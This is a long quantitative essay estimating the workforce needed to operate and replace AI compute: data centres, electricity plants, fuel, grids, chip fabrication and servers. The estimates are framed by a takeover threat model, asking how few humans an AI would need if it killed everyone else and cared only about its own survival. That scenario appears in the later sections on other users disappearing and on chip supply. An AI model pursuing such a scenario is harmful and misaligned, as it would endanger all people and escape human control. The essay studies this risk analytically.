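Plants outside the United States employ more people per gigawatt. *World Energy Employment 2025* (2025), the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual count, lists 2.2 million people in coal power, 57% of them operating existing plants. Gas and nuclear power employ 1.2 million each, with about half of the gas workers and 30% of the nuclear workers in operations. The world generates roughly 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, about 35% of it from coal, 22% from gas and 9% from nuclear. That makes about 1,000 operating workers per steady gigawatt for coal, 770 for gas and 1,100 for nuclear, or two to four times the American ratios. Part of the difference arises because the IEA includes engineering firms and other services. Lower wages and smaller plants probably explain much of the rest.

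### The people who supply the fuel

A gigawatt supplied for a year is 8.76 terawatt-hours. A gas plant that turns half the heat in its fuel into electricity burns about 1.75 billion cubic meters of gas to produce that much. The IEA counts about 600,000 gas supply workers in North America, leaving out power plant staff and gas retailers. The region produces around 1,250 billion cubic meters a year, so each billion cubic meters takes 480 workers, and a gigawatt takes 840. The same calculation for the whole world, which has 3.9 million gas workers and produces about 4,100 billion cubic meters a year, gives 1,700 workers per gigawatt.

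(American statistics can't settle this on their own. Department of Energy's *USEER 2025* (2025) finds 1,054,400 fuel workers in the United States, 76% of them in oil and gas, but it puts the two together.)

A power plant beside a pipeline needs only about 650 of those 840 people. By the IEA's breakdown of the world's gas workers, the other 23% or so either liquefy gas for shipping or work for utilities that distribute it to homes and businesses. The roughly one-third of oil and gas workers who develop new production are harder to exclude as builders rather than operators, because a gas well's output falls year by year and someone has to keep drilling just to hold production steady.

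A single gas field, rather than a continent-wide supply, could power a compute base of a few gigawatts. Vietnam's Block B–O Mon gas field and pipeline, a project the IEA mentions, has a planned capacity of 490 million cubic feet a day, enough to generate a steady 2.9 GW.

A coal plant burns around 4 million tonnes of coal a year for each gigawatt it steadily produces. North America has about 100,000 coal workers for some 500 million tonnes of output, so supplying one gigawatt takes about 800 people. Worldwide, 6.1 million people produce about 9 billion tonnes, and at that ratio the same supply takes about 2,700. The IEA finds that China and India have about three-quarters of the world's coal jobs, and many Indian mines employ people informally. The worldwide figure therefore reflects how those mines operate and is a poor guide to how many people the work requires.

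Supplying uranium takes far fewer workers because a reactor uses so little of it. The IEA estimates that about 100,000 people worldwide work in nuclear fuel and hydrogen combined. Dividing that total by the output of the world's reactors gives 310 workers per steady gigawatt, but the true number must be lower because some of them make hydrogen.

Solar, wind, hydroelectric and geothermal plants need no fuel workers. For other plants, the number of fuel workers matters over years, but if those workers all stopped tomorrow, the amount of fuel on site at each plant would matter first.

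| Plant | Fuel workers per steady GW | How long it runs on what it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | 840 in North America, 1,700 worldwide | Hours at most, or days if it has a tank of backup oil |
| Coal | 800 in North America, 2,700 worldwide | Weeks to a few months |
| Nuclear | Under 310 worldwide | Up to 18 to 24 months between refuelings |
| Hydropower | 0 | Indefinitely, though droughts cut output |
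| Wind and solar | 0 | Indefinitely, with batteries to cover some hours |

Gas plants are easy to staff, but they are a bad choice for anyone worried about interruptions because they need a working pipeline at nearly every moment. The pipeline needs compressors, and many of those run on electricity.

### Why grid labor doesn't shrink with the load

The IEA counts 8.5 million people working on the world's grids, a category that covers transmission, local distribution and storage. About 27% of them work on construction, and 530,000 make equipment such as transformers and meters. Another 56%, or about 4.8 million, work in operation and maintenance. The world's electricity output averages 3,540 GW, so that is about 1,350 operation and maintenance workers per gigawatt.

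The United States seems to need somewhat fewer people. The Department of Energy's *President Trump’s Energy Dominance Agenda is Delivering for American Energy Workers* reports that electric transmission and distribution gained 17,900 workers, a 2% rise, which implies a total of roughly 900,000. If 56% of them work in operation and maintenance, that is about 1,000 workers per gigawatt of the country's average generation of 487 GW.

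Workers per gigawatt is a misleading measure of grid labor, because very little of the work depends on how much power is flowing. Operators staff control rooms at all hours, matching generation to demand and deciding which lines to switch in or out. Line crews replace broken insulators and cut back trees. In the substations, where transformers change the voltage, electricians test circuit breakers and check the transformer oil. A branch that falls on a line does the same damage whether the line is carrying 1,000 MW or 50 MW, and the control room needs the same operators either way.

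Length is a better measure. The world has roughly 80 million kilometers of power lines, or one operation and maintenance worker for every 17 kilometers. Most of that length is low-voltage lines to homes, shops and farms. Data centers don't use these lines, but the lines share control rooms, depots and crews with the high-voltage lines that data centers do use.

Some grid jobs, such as connecting new buildings and reading meters, depend on having customers. Smart meters and inspection drones are already removing some of these jobs. The IEA reports that operation and maintenance fell from 59% of transmission and distribution jobs in 2019 to 56% in 2024, a small change for five years.

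Borrowing crews from a neighboring country can't always make up for a small workforce. The IEA reports that after storms in early 2025, several European countries had trouble using repair crews from abroad because crews from one country couldn't operate another's equipment. Each grid needs at least some people who know its switches and control software.

### A steady gigawatt from dedicated plants

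The Stargate campus in Abilene comes fairly close to having its own power supply. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* reports that the developer, Crusoe, finished 360 MW of on-site gas turbines in January 2026 and has ordered enough machines to reach nearly 1.2 GW, though the company hasn't said where all of them will go. At 0.11 workers per megawatt, the turbines built so far need a crew of about 40. The average American fossil-fuel generating establishment in the Bureau's data also employs about 40 people.

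Abilene isn't fully independent of the grid. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found that it was running at 0.6 GW in April on a mix of grid power and its own gas power, and Cleanview expects the gas turbines to become backup once the grid connection is large enough. But the Shackelford County and New Mexico campuses are planned to run only on their own gas plants, so a data center with dedicated plants is a realistic case.

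Now suppose a compute base draws a steady 1 GW and nobody else uses its plants or lines.

With gas, the plant crew is about 270 people. This is the combined figure for gas and coal, and it allows for the contractors and workers at government plants that the Bureau leaves out. Supplying the fuel takes another 840 people. The grid takes 20, assuming one dispatcher's post staffed around the clock (five people), a line crew of eight and seven substation electricians. The total is 1,130. Small turbines like those at Abilene waste more heat than large modern plants. At 38% efficiency, they would burn 2.3 billion cubic meters of gas a year and need 1,100 fuel workers instead of 840.

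A nuclear supply needs more people at the plant. The Bureau's figure of 420 per gigawatt is too low, because it counts the output of government reactors but not their workers. The Department of Energy reports that nuclear power gained 2,300 workers, a 4% rise, which implies about 60,000 in total, or 675 per steady gigawatt. That is probably too high, since the department's survey includes many workers besides plant staff. We use 550, about midway between the two estimates. A reactor also stops for several weeks to refuel, so a data center that needs steady power must have a backup. A standby gas plant with 40 workers brings the number to about 600, plus 310 for nuclear fuel and 20 for the grid.

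A data center that runs on solar power needs batteries to keep running at night. Producing an average of 1 GW takes 4.3 GW of panels, but roughly two-thirds of the energy has to pass through the batteries, which lose some of it, so the requirement rises to about 4.7 GW. Short winter days raise it further. Six gigawatts is a reasonable figure for a sunny region, although the data center would still have to find other power or turn off some chips during long cloudy spells. At 0.114 workers per megawatt, 6 GW of panels needs about 690 people.

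There is no good official coefficient for batteries. The IEA estimates that they account for around 2% of grid employment worldwide, but that includes people installing new ones. The example therefore assumes 20 gigawatt-hours of storage, enough for 20 hours, in 5,000 containers of 4 megawatt-hours each, with one technician for every 50 containers. That adds 100 people. The panels also cover a large area and need more lines to collect their output, so the example allows for 50 grid workers instead of 20.

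| Workers for a steady 1 GW | Gas | Nuclear | Solar with batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 270 | 600 | 790 |
| Fuel | 840 | 310 | 0 |
| Grid | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 1,130 | 930 | 840 |

The totals are so close that errors in them could change their order. The workers' locations differ much more. Three-quarters of the gas workers are at wells and pipelines, possibly hundreds of kilometers away, while everyone in the solar column works at the solar farm or on its lines. Solar looks even better if we count only the people who must come to work this month, because dirty panels and a few failed inverters reduce a solar farm's output gradually, while a gas plant stops without gas.

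None of these numbers includes the people who make turbines, panels and transformers, who belong to the replacement workforce.

### A share of everyone's energy workers

The IEA estimates that data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 1.6% of the world's output. It counts 22.6 million workers in power generation and grids, 6.1 million in coal supply and 3.9 million in gas supply, for a total of 32.6 million. (This leaves out oil workers, because oil is mostly used for transport, and nuclear fuel workers, because there are too few to affect the estimate much.) Data centers' share of that total is 510,000 people. Since 485 terawatt-hours over a year is an average of 55 gigawatts, that is about 9,200 people per gigawatt.

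That is eight to eleven times as many people as the dedicated supplies need. The table below breaks down the total of 9,200, with small differences due to rounding.

| Group | Workers worldwide | Per steady GW |
|---|---|---|
| Building power plants and grids | 7.3 million | 2,060 |
| Making power equipment | 3.5 million | 990 |
| Wholesale and transport | 2.5 million | 710 |
| Utilities and professional services | 9.4 million | 2,660 |
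| Coal supply | 6.1 million | 1,720 |
| Gas supply | 3.9 million | 1,100 |

A third of these people work in construction or manufacturing, and most of that third are expanding the power system. The world added 540 GW of solar capacity in 2024. The count also includes all coal and gas workers, although only around two-thirds of coal and two-fifths of gas go to power plants. Counting only those shares of the coal and gas workers, plus the 9.4 million people in utilities and professional services, leaves 15 million people, or 4,250 per gigawatt and 235,000 for all data centers.

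This narrower share is still about four times the dedicated count. Much of the remaining gap is in the grid, where a proportional share includes 1,350 operation and maintenance workers and a dedicated supply needs 20 to 50. A proportional share treats each kilowatt-hour as equally hard to deliver, so it assigns data centers part of the work of running wires to every village. But a large data center takes its power in bulk at one high-voltage connection, which is about the easiest way to deliver electricity.

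The rest comes from differences between countries. India has 1.8 million grid workers and North America has 1.0 million, although India generates less than half as much electricity. A worldwide average therefore attributes some Indian line workers and coal miners to data centers in Virginia. Using only American data still gives a high figure, mainly because the Department of Energy's survey includes builders and suppliers. It counts 919,000 generation jobs and roughly 900,000 electric grid jobs, or about 3,700 per steady gigawatt before adding any fuel workers.

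A proportional share measures how much of today's energy labor goes into data centers' electricity, if we spread the labor evenly over every unit sold. A dedicated count estimates how many people it would take to keep a particular set of chips powered. The dedicated count comes much closer to answering Cotra's question of how many people could die without the AIs being any worse off.

The central coefficient for electricity is therefore 1.0 worker per megawatt of steady draw, covering plant, fuel and grid. This is twice the central coefficient for the data center's own staff. The low coefficient is 0.65, based on a gas supply with 210 workers at the plant, about 430 in fuel and 20 on the grid. It assumes no liquefaction, household distribution or new drilling, so it holds only while the existing wells last. The high coefficient is 4.2, from the narrower proportional share. All three apply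 to average draw, so a site with 100 MW of facility power that averages 80 MW counts as 80 MW. Small sites need more workers per megawatt because they spread their round-the-clock posts over fewer megawatts.

### If the other users disappear

Most data centers share a grid with millions of other users, and the proportional count would break down if those users vanished, as they would if an AI killed everyone except the workers it needed. Data centers' share of electricity use would jump from 1.6% to 100%, and the formula would assign all 32.6 million energy workers to them, even though the chips were drawing as much power as before.

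That isn't a sensible estimate of what they would need, but there is some truth in it. If a region uses 20 GW on average, including a 1 GW data center, then at the American ratio of 1,000 grid operation and maintenance workers per gigawatt it has 20,000 of them, and the data center's proportional share is 1,000. If the other 19 GW of demand disappears, the region no longer needs most of the meter readers and others who dealt with customers, but keeping the whole grid in repair still takes nearly 20,000 people, all of them now working for one data center.

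The obvious response is to abandon most of the grid. Suppose the data center keeps 500 kilometers of high-voltage line to two or three good power plants. At one worker per 17 kilometers, that takes about 30 people, plus perhaps another 30 for substations and a control room. The number of grid workers could therefore range from about 60 to nearly 20,000, depending on how much of the grid is maintained.

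Getting from the large grid to the small one would be difficult. If most demand vanished at once, generators would speed up and their protective systems would disconnect them. The data center would probably lose grid power too, until someone restarted the plants and isolated the lines worth keeping. A slower decline would also cause trouble, because voltage rises on long lines that carry little power and large plants can't run steadily at a few percent of their capacity. A site with its own turbines that could already run apart from the grid would avoid most of these problems.

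Fuel would last much longer without the other users. American coal plants generate 81 GW on average. If they hold 60 days' worth of coal, their piles could supply 1 GW for 13 years, although the coal is spread across many plants, and old piles lose quality and sometimes catch fire. Existing gas wells could also supply 1 GW for a long time without new drilling.

The gas would still have to be delivered, though. If a pipeline has a crew of 200 and serves twenty customers of equal size, each one accounts for ten workers. If only one customer remained, it would need all 200, because the same compressors and valves would still need workers. The problem is worse for nuclear fuel. Steps between the mine and the reactor, such as enrichment and fuel rod manufacture, take place at specialized plants that probably need hundreds of people each, however few reactors they serve. Keeping those plants open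 for a single reactor would raise the number of its fuel workers from 310 to well over 1,000.

For a dedicated solar supply, the number stays at about 840, because solar power uses no fuel and the supply's lines already serve only one customer.

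## How many people replace the hardware and buildings

Chips, pumps and buildings wear out, and people have to make and install the replacements. If AI hardware lasts five years, 6 GW of the world's 30 GW must be replaced each year. A ten-year lifetime would halve that to 3 GW, along with the number of people needed to make it. The number of workers therefore depends as much on how long the hardware lasts as on the labor that goes into each megawatt, and people argue about the lifetime more than any other number.

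### How long AI chips last

Most of the argument about how long AI chips last is about accounting. Rajgopal (2026) explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a company that expects a $40,000 chip to last four years records a cost of $10,000 a year. Assuming eight years halves that annual cost and raises reported profit. The investor Michael Burry thinks the big tech companies assume their chips will last too long, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, says software keeps old hardware productive. Rajgopal adds that a company may have to spend heavily on new chips even when its old ones still work, because its rivals are buying better ones.

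An AI trying to keep a fixed stock of chips running has no rivals to keep up with, so it only needs to replace a chip when the chip physically fails. Short estimates of chip lifespan usually conflate physical failure with obsolescence. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Patel and Dean, 2025) writes off chips after three years because newer designs make the old ones irrelevant.

Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the claim that chips burn out within three years to an anonymous investor's Twitter post quoting an unnamed Google architect. The quote probably came from a service that pays insiders for interviews, where it helps to sound confident.

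Another pessimistic figure is the 9% annual GPU failure rate that SpaceDaily reports from a Meta study of its Llama model. This rate counts training stoppages rather than GPUs that had to be replaced. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs stopped the job 148 times and faulty GPU memory stopped it another 72 times, which works out to nine stoppages a year for every hundred GPUs. Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that most memory errors don't permanently disable the card. The chip swaps the faulty row of memory for a spare one, and the job restarts.

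Counts of replaced cards give much lower rates. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes error logs from Delta, a University of Illinois cluster, covering 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. Servers were available 99.3% to 99.4% of the time. According to Zeoli, the operators replaced six cards in those periods, or 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year.

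Those rates imply four A100s and two H100s. With only two cards in 243 GPU-years, the true H100 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year. The H100s were also busy only 41% of the time on average and had been running for less than five months, so their data provide almost no evidence about older cards.

Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019, provides better evidence of how GPUs fail as they age. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers 19,319 of its GPUs installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22%) failed, with failures peaking at around three and a half years. Both recorded types of failure were signs of bad resistors on the circuit board. Titan had 19,200 GPU slots but used more than 30,000 GPUs over its lifetime, so the operators must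 have removed thousands of old cards that hadn't failed yet. Few of the newer cards failed before the machine closed.

A single cheap part can ruin a generation of chips, and temperature also affects how long chips last. Goedecke reads Titan's survival chart as showing that over 95% of the GPUs in the coolest part of each cabinet survived three years. At six years, survival there ranged from just over 60% to more than 90%, depending on the GPU's position.

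Cloud companies' behavior fits a chip life of more than five years. Google shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight years. Zeoli notes that chip failure was not the reason in either case. Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server, though Goedecke acknowledges that it may have spare ones to swap in. Fortune (2025) cites the research firm Alpine Macro as arguing that older chips are good enough for answering users' queries, where using more chips can make up for their slower speed.

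AI Impacts, a research group, gives a hardware lifetime of five to seven years. Five years is a cautious central value for a fixed stock, because servers also contain fans, pumps and power supplies, which have been studied less. A company racing its competitors might replace its hardware after three years, while hardware that is kept cool and well repaired could last ten.

All of these figures are long-run averages. Zeoli calculates that if the stock of chips grows by 50% a year, 61% of them are two years old or younger, compared with 33% if the stock isn't growing. The world's AI chips are therefore unusually young, and if growth stopped now, few would need replacing for several years.

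### The firms behind a server

Several industries supply the labor in a new chip, and most of them also make parts for phones, cars and laptops. A simple way to estimate the labor per gigawatt of AI hardware is to multiply each industry's headcount by AI's share of its output, then divide by the gigawatts of AI hardware shipped. The world's stock of AI hardware roughly doubled in 2025, to an estimated 30 GW (Epoch AI), so about 15 GW shipped that year.

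TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI processors, had about 84,000 employees at the end of 2024. Patel and Dean estimate that AI brought in around $30 billion of its expected $110 billion revenue in 2025, or 27%. That share assigns 23,000 of its employees to AI, or 1.5 for each megawatt shipped. (AI chips are expensive, so their share of the work may be somewhat lower than their share of the revenue.)

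The table applies the same method to memory, packaging and chipmaking machines. The machine makers include ASML, a Dutch firm with about 44,000 employees. It is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The headcounts are rounded and date from around 2024, and every AI share except TSMC's is an assumption.

| Activity | Employees | AI's share | Working on AI | Person-years per MW shipped |
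|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making processors (TSMC) | 84,000 | 27% | 23,000 | 1.5 |
| Memory (SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung's memory business) | 150,000 | 20% | 30,000 | 2.0 |
| Packaging and testing outside TSMC | 125,000 | 8% | 10,000 | 0.7 |
| Chipmaking machines (ASML and four other large firms) | 130,000 | 15% | 20,000 | 1.3 |
| Total | 489,000 | | 83,000 | 5.5 |

Doubling all three assumed shares would raise the total from 5.5 to 9.5. If the equipment lasts five years, that adds 0.8 workers per megawatt of stock, which is noticeable but doesn't change the overall conclusion. The table leaves out chip designers such as Nvidia's engineers, because a fixed stock can be maintained with chips of the same design.

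The number of people who build servers is harder to estimate. The companies that assemble them, such as Foxconn and Quanta, also employ hundreds of thousands of workers to make phones and laptops, so their headcounts are almost useless here. Counting racks works better. An Nvidia GB200 rack holds 72 chips and draws 132 kilowatts, and SemiAnalysis puts its price at $3.1 million, or $3.9 million with networking and storage. After allowing for cooling and losses, a gigawatt of facility power supports about 6,000 racks. Replacing 6 GW a year would take 36,000 racks, or about a hundred a day.

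If each rack takes two person-years of work, the racks take 12 person-years per megawatt, over twice the total for the chips. This work includes making the circuit boards, cables, power supplies, cooling plates and network switches, as well as final assembly and testing. The true figure could easily be half or double this. Chip factories are highly automated, while wiring up a rack still takes a lot of manual work. Discussions of AI's supply chain concentrate on chip factories because few companies can run them.

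Transformers, switchgear, generators and chillers usually stay when the owner replaces the servers, so the labor of making them is spread over a longer period. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment mostly for data centers, had about 31,000 employees at the end of 2024. If it supplies a fifth of the equipment for 15 GW of new capacity, supplying all of it takes about 155,000 people, or about 10 person-years per megawatt. The one-fifth share is a guess, but even double that labor, spread over a twenty-year life, would come to only about one worker per megawatt.

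### Builders

*GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes that construction takes 5 person-years of on-site work per megawatt of new data center capacity, 6 per megawatt of power plant and 0.05 per megawatt of transmission. This work is done once, so spreading the 5 person-years for a data center over 25 years gives an average of 0.2 workers per megawatt.

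CSIS chose these totals as rough allowances rather than measurements from finished sites, then used official statistics to divide them among electricians, welders and other trades. We can check the totals against the 1.2 GW campus in Abilene. Patel and Dean report that over 5,000 people were building it, or 4.2 per megawatt, and that a site of this size takes about two years. If the crew averaged 60% of that number over the two years, the job took 6,000 person-years, or 5 per megawatt, the same as CSIS's figure. If the crew was at full strength throughout, the job took 8.3 person-years per megawatt. CSIS doesn't specify whether its megawatts are IT power or facility power, which could make a difference of up to 40%.

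The transmission figure looks too low. It is 50 person-years per gigawatt connected, or 25 people for two years, whether the line is one kilometer long or two hundred. This hardly matters, because even ten times the labor would add only 0.02 workers per megawatt, averaged over 25 years.

Replacing power plants takes more people. A gas supply needs perhaps 1.25 MW of turbines per megawatt of load, to cover breakdowns and maintenance. Using CSIS's figure, the building work takes 6 person-years per megawatt of turbines. Patel and Dean report that the three largest turbine makers expect to earn $100 billion from about 100 GW, or $1 million per megawatt. At $250,000 of revenue per worker, manufacturing takes another 4 person-years. The total is 10 person-years per megawatt of turbines, or 12.5 per megawatt of load. Spread over 25 years, that is 0.5 workers per megawatt of load.

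Solar needs the fewest operating workers, about 840 for a steady gigawatt against 1,130 for gas, but it loses that advantage once construction is counted. A steady gigawatt takes about 6 GW of panels. At CSIS's rate, building them takes 36,000 person-years, which adds 1,440 workers when averaged over 25 years. Patel and Dean similarly suggest that installing enough tracking panels for a 1 GW data center would take 30,000 people. They also cite an estimate that panels fixed to the ground would need only a few thousand, in which case solar would still need fewer workers than gas. The way the panels are mounted may therefore affect the number of workers more than the choice between solar and gas.

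Expanding capacity takes far more builders than replacing what already exists. In CSIS's highest scenario, which adds 50 GW of generation, the United States needs 140,000 more skilled tradespeople by 2030. Replacing 50 GW of data centers and the same amount of generation over 25 years would occupy about 22,000 builders at any time.

### Workers per megawatt for replacement

Adding these up gives a central coefficient of 4.7 workers per megawatt of facility power.

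| What is replaced | Person-years per MW | Lifetime in years | Workers per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, memory and packaging, with the machines that make them | 5.5 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Servers and networking | 12 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Cooling and electrical equipment | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Data center buildings | 5 | 25 | 0.2 |
| Gas plants and turbines | 12.5 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 4.7 |

Replacing the hardware and buildings for 30 GW of AI computing takes about 141,000 people, or 4.7 per megawatt. That is about three times as many as it takes to run them, since the central estimates for operation are 0.5 workers per megawatt in the data center and 1.0 per megawatt for its electricity.

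Most of the uncertainty comes from how long the hardware lasts and how much labor goes into each rack. A ten-year life and one person-year per rack give a low estimate of 2,400 people per gigawatt, or about 70,000 for 30 GW. A three-year life and four person-years per rack give a high estimate of 11,000 per gigawatt, or 330,000. Installing the replacement racks adds only about 27 people per gigawatt, assuming 1,200 racks a year at 40 hours each.

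If the site runs on solar power, the 0.5 for gas plants should rise to about 1.4, plus the people needed to make the panels and batteries.

### Why a small stock may need a large chip industry

These estimates assume that other customers keep the rest of the chip industry going. TSMC can devote 27% of its effort to AI because phones and laptops pay for much of the other 73%. Without those customers, AI alone would have to support every plant it needed. A pipeline that lost nineteen of its twenty customers would have the same problem, but chipmaking is much harder to shrink.

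If AI hardware takes 5.5 person-years per megawatt to make and lasts five years, replacing it for 1 GW of AI computing takes the work of 1,100 people across chips, memory, packaging and chipmaking machines. A 100 MW site needs the work of 110, though these would be part of a larger workforce, since 110 people could not run a modern chip industry.

One processor factory and one memory factory might need 3,000 people each, and packaging another 1,000. The machine makers might get by with a quarter of their 130,000 employees if they gave up sales, new designs and most new machines, and kept only enough people for repairs, spare parts and an occasional replacement. Silicon wafers, gases and chemicals might take another 10,000, for a total of about 50,000. These are guesses, and they leave out most of the suppliers' own suppliers. ASML alone has more than 5,000 suppliers, according to *The Silicon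 Leash*, a blog post arguing that chips will keep AI dependent on people for at least 10 to 20 years.

| Size of stock | Share of today's chip industry | Minimum if AI is the only customer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 110 | about 50,000 |
| 1 GW | 1,100 | about 50,000 |
| 30 GW | 33,000 | about 50,000 |

On these numbers, the minimum workforce is larger than the proportional share, even for all the AI in the world. For a 100 MW site, the minimum is 500 workers per megawatt, compared with a proportional share of 1.1.

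*The Silicon Leash* makes the most detailed case for a minimum. It says chip factories are comfortably profitable above 80% of capacity, break even around 70% and can't survive below 50% to 60%. Suppliers face the same problem. A maker of light-sensitive chemicals that loses its automotive and electronics customers will close the product line rather than shrink it to match demand from AI. AI Impacts adds that each step of the supply chain has only a few key companies, so losing one could stop the whole chain.

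But those thresholds are about profit. A factory running at 5% of capacity loses a lot of money but still makes chips, and an AI with no shareholders could accept the loss. The real minimum is the number of people needed to operate and repair each kind of machine, which no source gives. It could well be below 50,000, but it could also be much higher once the 5,000 suppliers are included.

The argument has a more serious weakness, which is that chips can be stored. A stock of 1 GW with a five-year life uses 10 GW of chips in fifty years, and at the 2025 rate the industry ships that much in eight months. It could make the whole supply at once and then close. Averaged over the fifty years, the 55,000 person-years of work would come back to 1,100 workers. This plan depends on stored chips still working after decades, which nobody has tested with this generation, and on not needing the factory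 again, because much of the skill would leave with its staff. The minimum therefore constrains continuous chip production much more than it constrains a small stock that can be supplied from a stockpile.

Another option is to make simpler chips. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, without the most advanced lithography machines, and Huawei's newer AI chips come largely from Chinese factories that don't have them. This removes the need for the most specialized supplier, but an older factory still uses hundreds of other machines and materials.

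Older chips use more electricity for the same computation. According to figures Goedecke cites, the newer B100 draws twice as much power as the A100 and does five times the work, so A100s need 2.5 times as much power for the same computation. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips that are *n* years behind need 1.4ⁿ times the power, which is 5.4 times at five years and 29 times at ten.

Each extra gigawatt of power needs about 1,500 more operating workers, using the central estimate. To match 1 GW of current chips, a stock five years behind needs 5.4 GW and 6,600 more operating workers. Using the older chips saves workers overall if it cuts the 50,000 by more than 6,600, without counting the larger number of servers. A stock ten years behind needs 42,000 more operating workers, which would cancel most of the savings even if it eliminated all 50,000. An AI that cared only about surviving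 could avoid needing the extra power and workers by running slowly on old chips with the power it already had.

The minimum-scale argument holds for anyone who wants a continuing supply of modern chips, but is much weaker otherwise. The difference between 33,000 and 50,000 determines the answer for a single site, but for a stock the size of the world's it is smaller than the uncertainty about server assembly.

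### If nobody replaced anything

Suppose production stops but the operating workforce carries on. If a constant fraction *f* of the working chips fails permanently each year, the share of the original chips still working after *t* years is (1 − *f*)ᵗ.

A constant rate is too kind to old equipment, however, and Titan's GPUs failed more often as they aged. A standard way to describe this is a Weibull curve, in which the failure rate rises with time:

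$$S(t) = e^{-(t/9.9)^{2.5}}$$

On this curve, 95% of chips survive three years and 75% survive six, which is roughly what Goedecke reads off the chart for Titan's best-cooled GPUs.

| Permanent failures | Working after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% a year, as with Delta's H100s | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 3% a year | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 9% a year, if every GPU stoppage at Meta had been a dead chip | 62% | 39% | 15% |
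| 2% a month, the low end of IBM's hardware failures | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| Rising with age, as on Titan | 83% | 36% | 0.3% |

The 2% a month that *ReviveMoE* cites from IBM is too high as a forecast, because it counts every failure as permanent, but vendors could repair many of them. The second-hand cluster described earlier, which is near the middle of the table, needed eight new parts in a year for its 128 GPUs, or 6%, although not every part was a GPU.

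A steady loss of 3% a year and the Titan curve leave almost the same number of chips after five years. After twenty years, the steady rate would leave more than half of the original 20 million chips, while the Titan curve would leave about 60,000. Five years of records from today's AI clusters therefore won't show how many chips would last twenty years. On the Titan curve, 30 GW falls to about 11 GW after ten years, which is still nearly six times OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

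These percentages assume that technicians take spare parts from dead machines, which keeps many more servers running. For example, if a server needs all ten of its parts to run, and each part has a 3% chance of failing in a year, only 22% of servers will still have all ten original parts working after five years, and only 5% after ten. But 86% of the individual parts will still work after five years and 74% after ten, so technicians can keep nearly those shares of the servers running by combining the good parts. This works only while the parts are interchangeable, and a shared defect like the one in Titan's resistors would ruin the spares too.

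An AI that needed less computing could also switch most of the chips off and keep them as spares. On the Titan curve the average chip lasts 8.8 years, so 30 GW of chips would provide about 260 gigawatt-years of use. That is enough to run 1 GW for more than two centuries if idle chips didn't age. Capacitors dry out and seals degrade even in idle chips, but running 1 GW for several decades seems plausible.

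Without new parts, the power supply might fail long before then, leaving a site with plenty of working chips and no steady power to run them. A gas turbine running continuously needs new blades and other hot parts every three or four years, and a site without replacements would have to take them from other turbines. Solar panels lose only about half a percent of their output a year, but their batteries and inverters typically last ten to fifteen years.

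## Totals for small, large and worldwide compute bases

Running all the AI chips sold through 2025 takes about 45,000 people, and replacing the hardware and buildings as they wear out takes about 141,000 more. These totals come from multiplying the coefficients for data centers, electricity and replacement by 30 GW, so any error in the coefficients carries over to the totals.

The electricity coefficient covers power plants, fuel and the grid. Splitting the central value of 1.0 worker per megawatt in the proportions of a dedicated gas supply gives 0.24 for the plant, 0.74 for fuel and 0.02 for the grid. Nuclear or solar power would move workers from the gas wells to the plant without changing the total much. The high value of 4.2 comes from data centers' share of the world's energy workers and splits into 1.3 for plants, 1.6 for fuel and 1.3 for the grid.

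For 30 GW, the central operating workforce is

$$30{,}000 \times (0.50 + 0.24 + 0.74 + 0.02) = 15{,}000 + 7{,}200 + 22{,}200 + 600 = 45{,}000$$

The replacement workforce adds up chips, servers, cooling and electrical equipment, data center buildings, and gas plants, in that order:

$$30{,}000 \times (1.1 + 2.4 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5) = 33{,}000 + 72{,}000 + 15{,}000 + 6{,}000 + 15{,}000 = 141{,}000$$

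The table gives the central value for each size, with the low and high values in brackets.

| Workers (FTEs) | 10 MW | 1 GW | 30 GW | 370 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 30 (10–35) | 500 (150–1,500) | 15,000 (4,500–45,000) | 185,000 (56,000–555,000) |
| Generation | 10 (5–15) | 240 (210–1,300) | 7,200 (6,300–39,000) | 89,000 (78,000–481,000) |
| Fuel | 7 (4–16) | 740 (420–1,600) | 22,200 (12,600–48,000) | 274,000 (155,000–592,000) |
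| Grid | 0 (0–13) | 20 (20–1,300) | 600 (600–39,000) | 7,000 (7,000–481,000) |
| **Operating workforce** | 47 (19–79) | 1,500 (800–5,700) | 45,000 (24,000–171,000) | 555,000 (296,000–2.1 million) |
| **Replacement workforce** | 47 (24–110) | 4,700 (2,400–11,000) | 141,000 (72,000–330,000) | 1.7 million (0.9–4.1 million) |
| **Both** | 94 (43–189) | 6,200 (3,200–16,700) | 186,000 (96,000–501,000) | 2.3 million (1.2–6.2 million) |

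At 10 MW, the central coefficient implies five data center employees, enough to fill one round-the-clock post. But the table uses about 30, the usual staff of a small site, with a low value of two posts and a high value of seven, from the Uptime Institute. It also assumes the cluster has its own small power plant, with one to three posts. The other rows are the cluster's share of the workforce in industries that serve many customers.

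The electricity figures are based on sites running at full power all year. If sites averaged 80% of full power, a 30 GW compute base would need 6,000 fewer energy workers.

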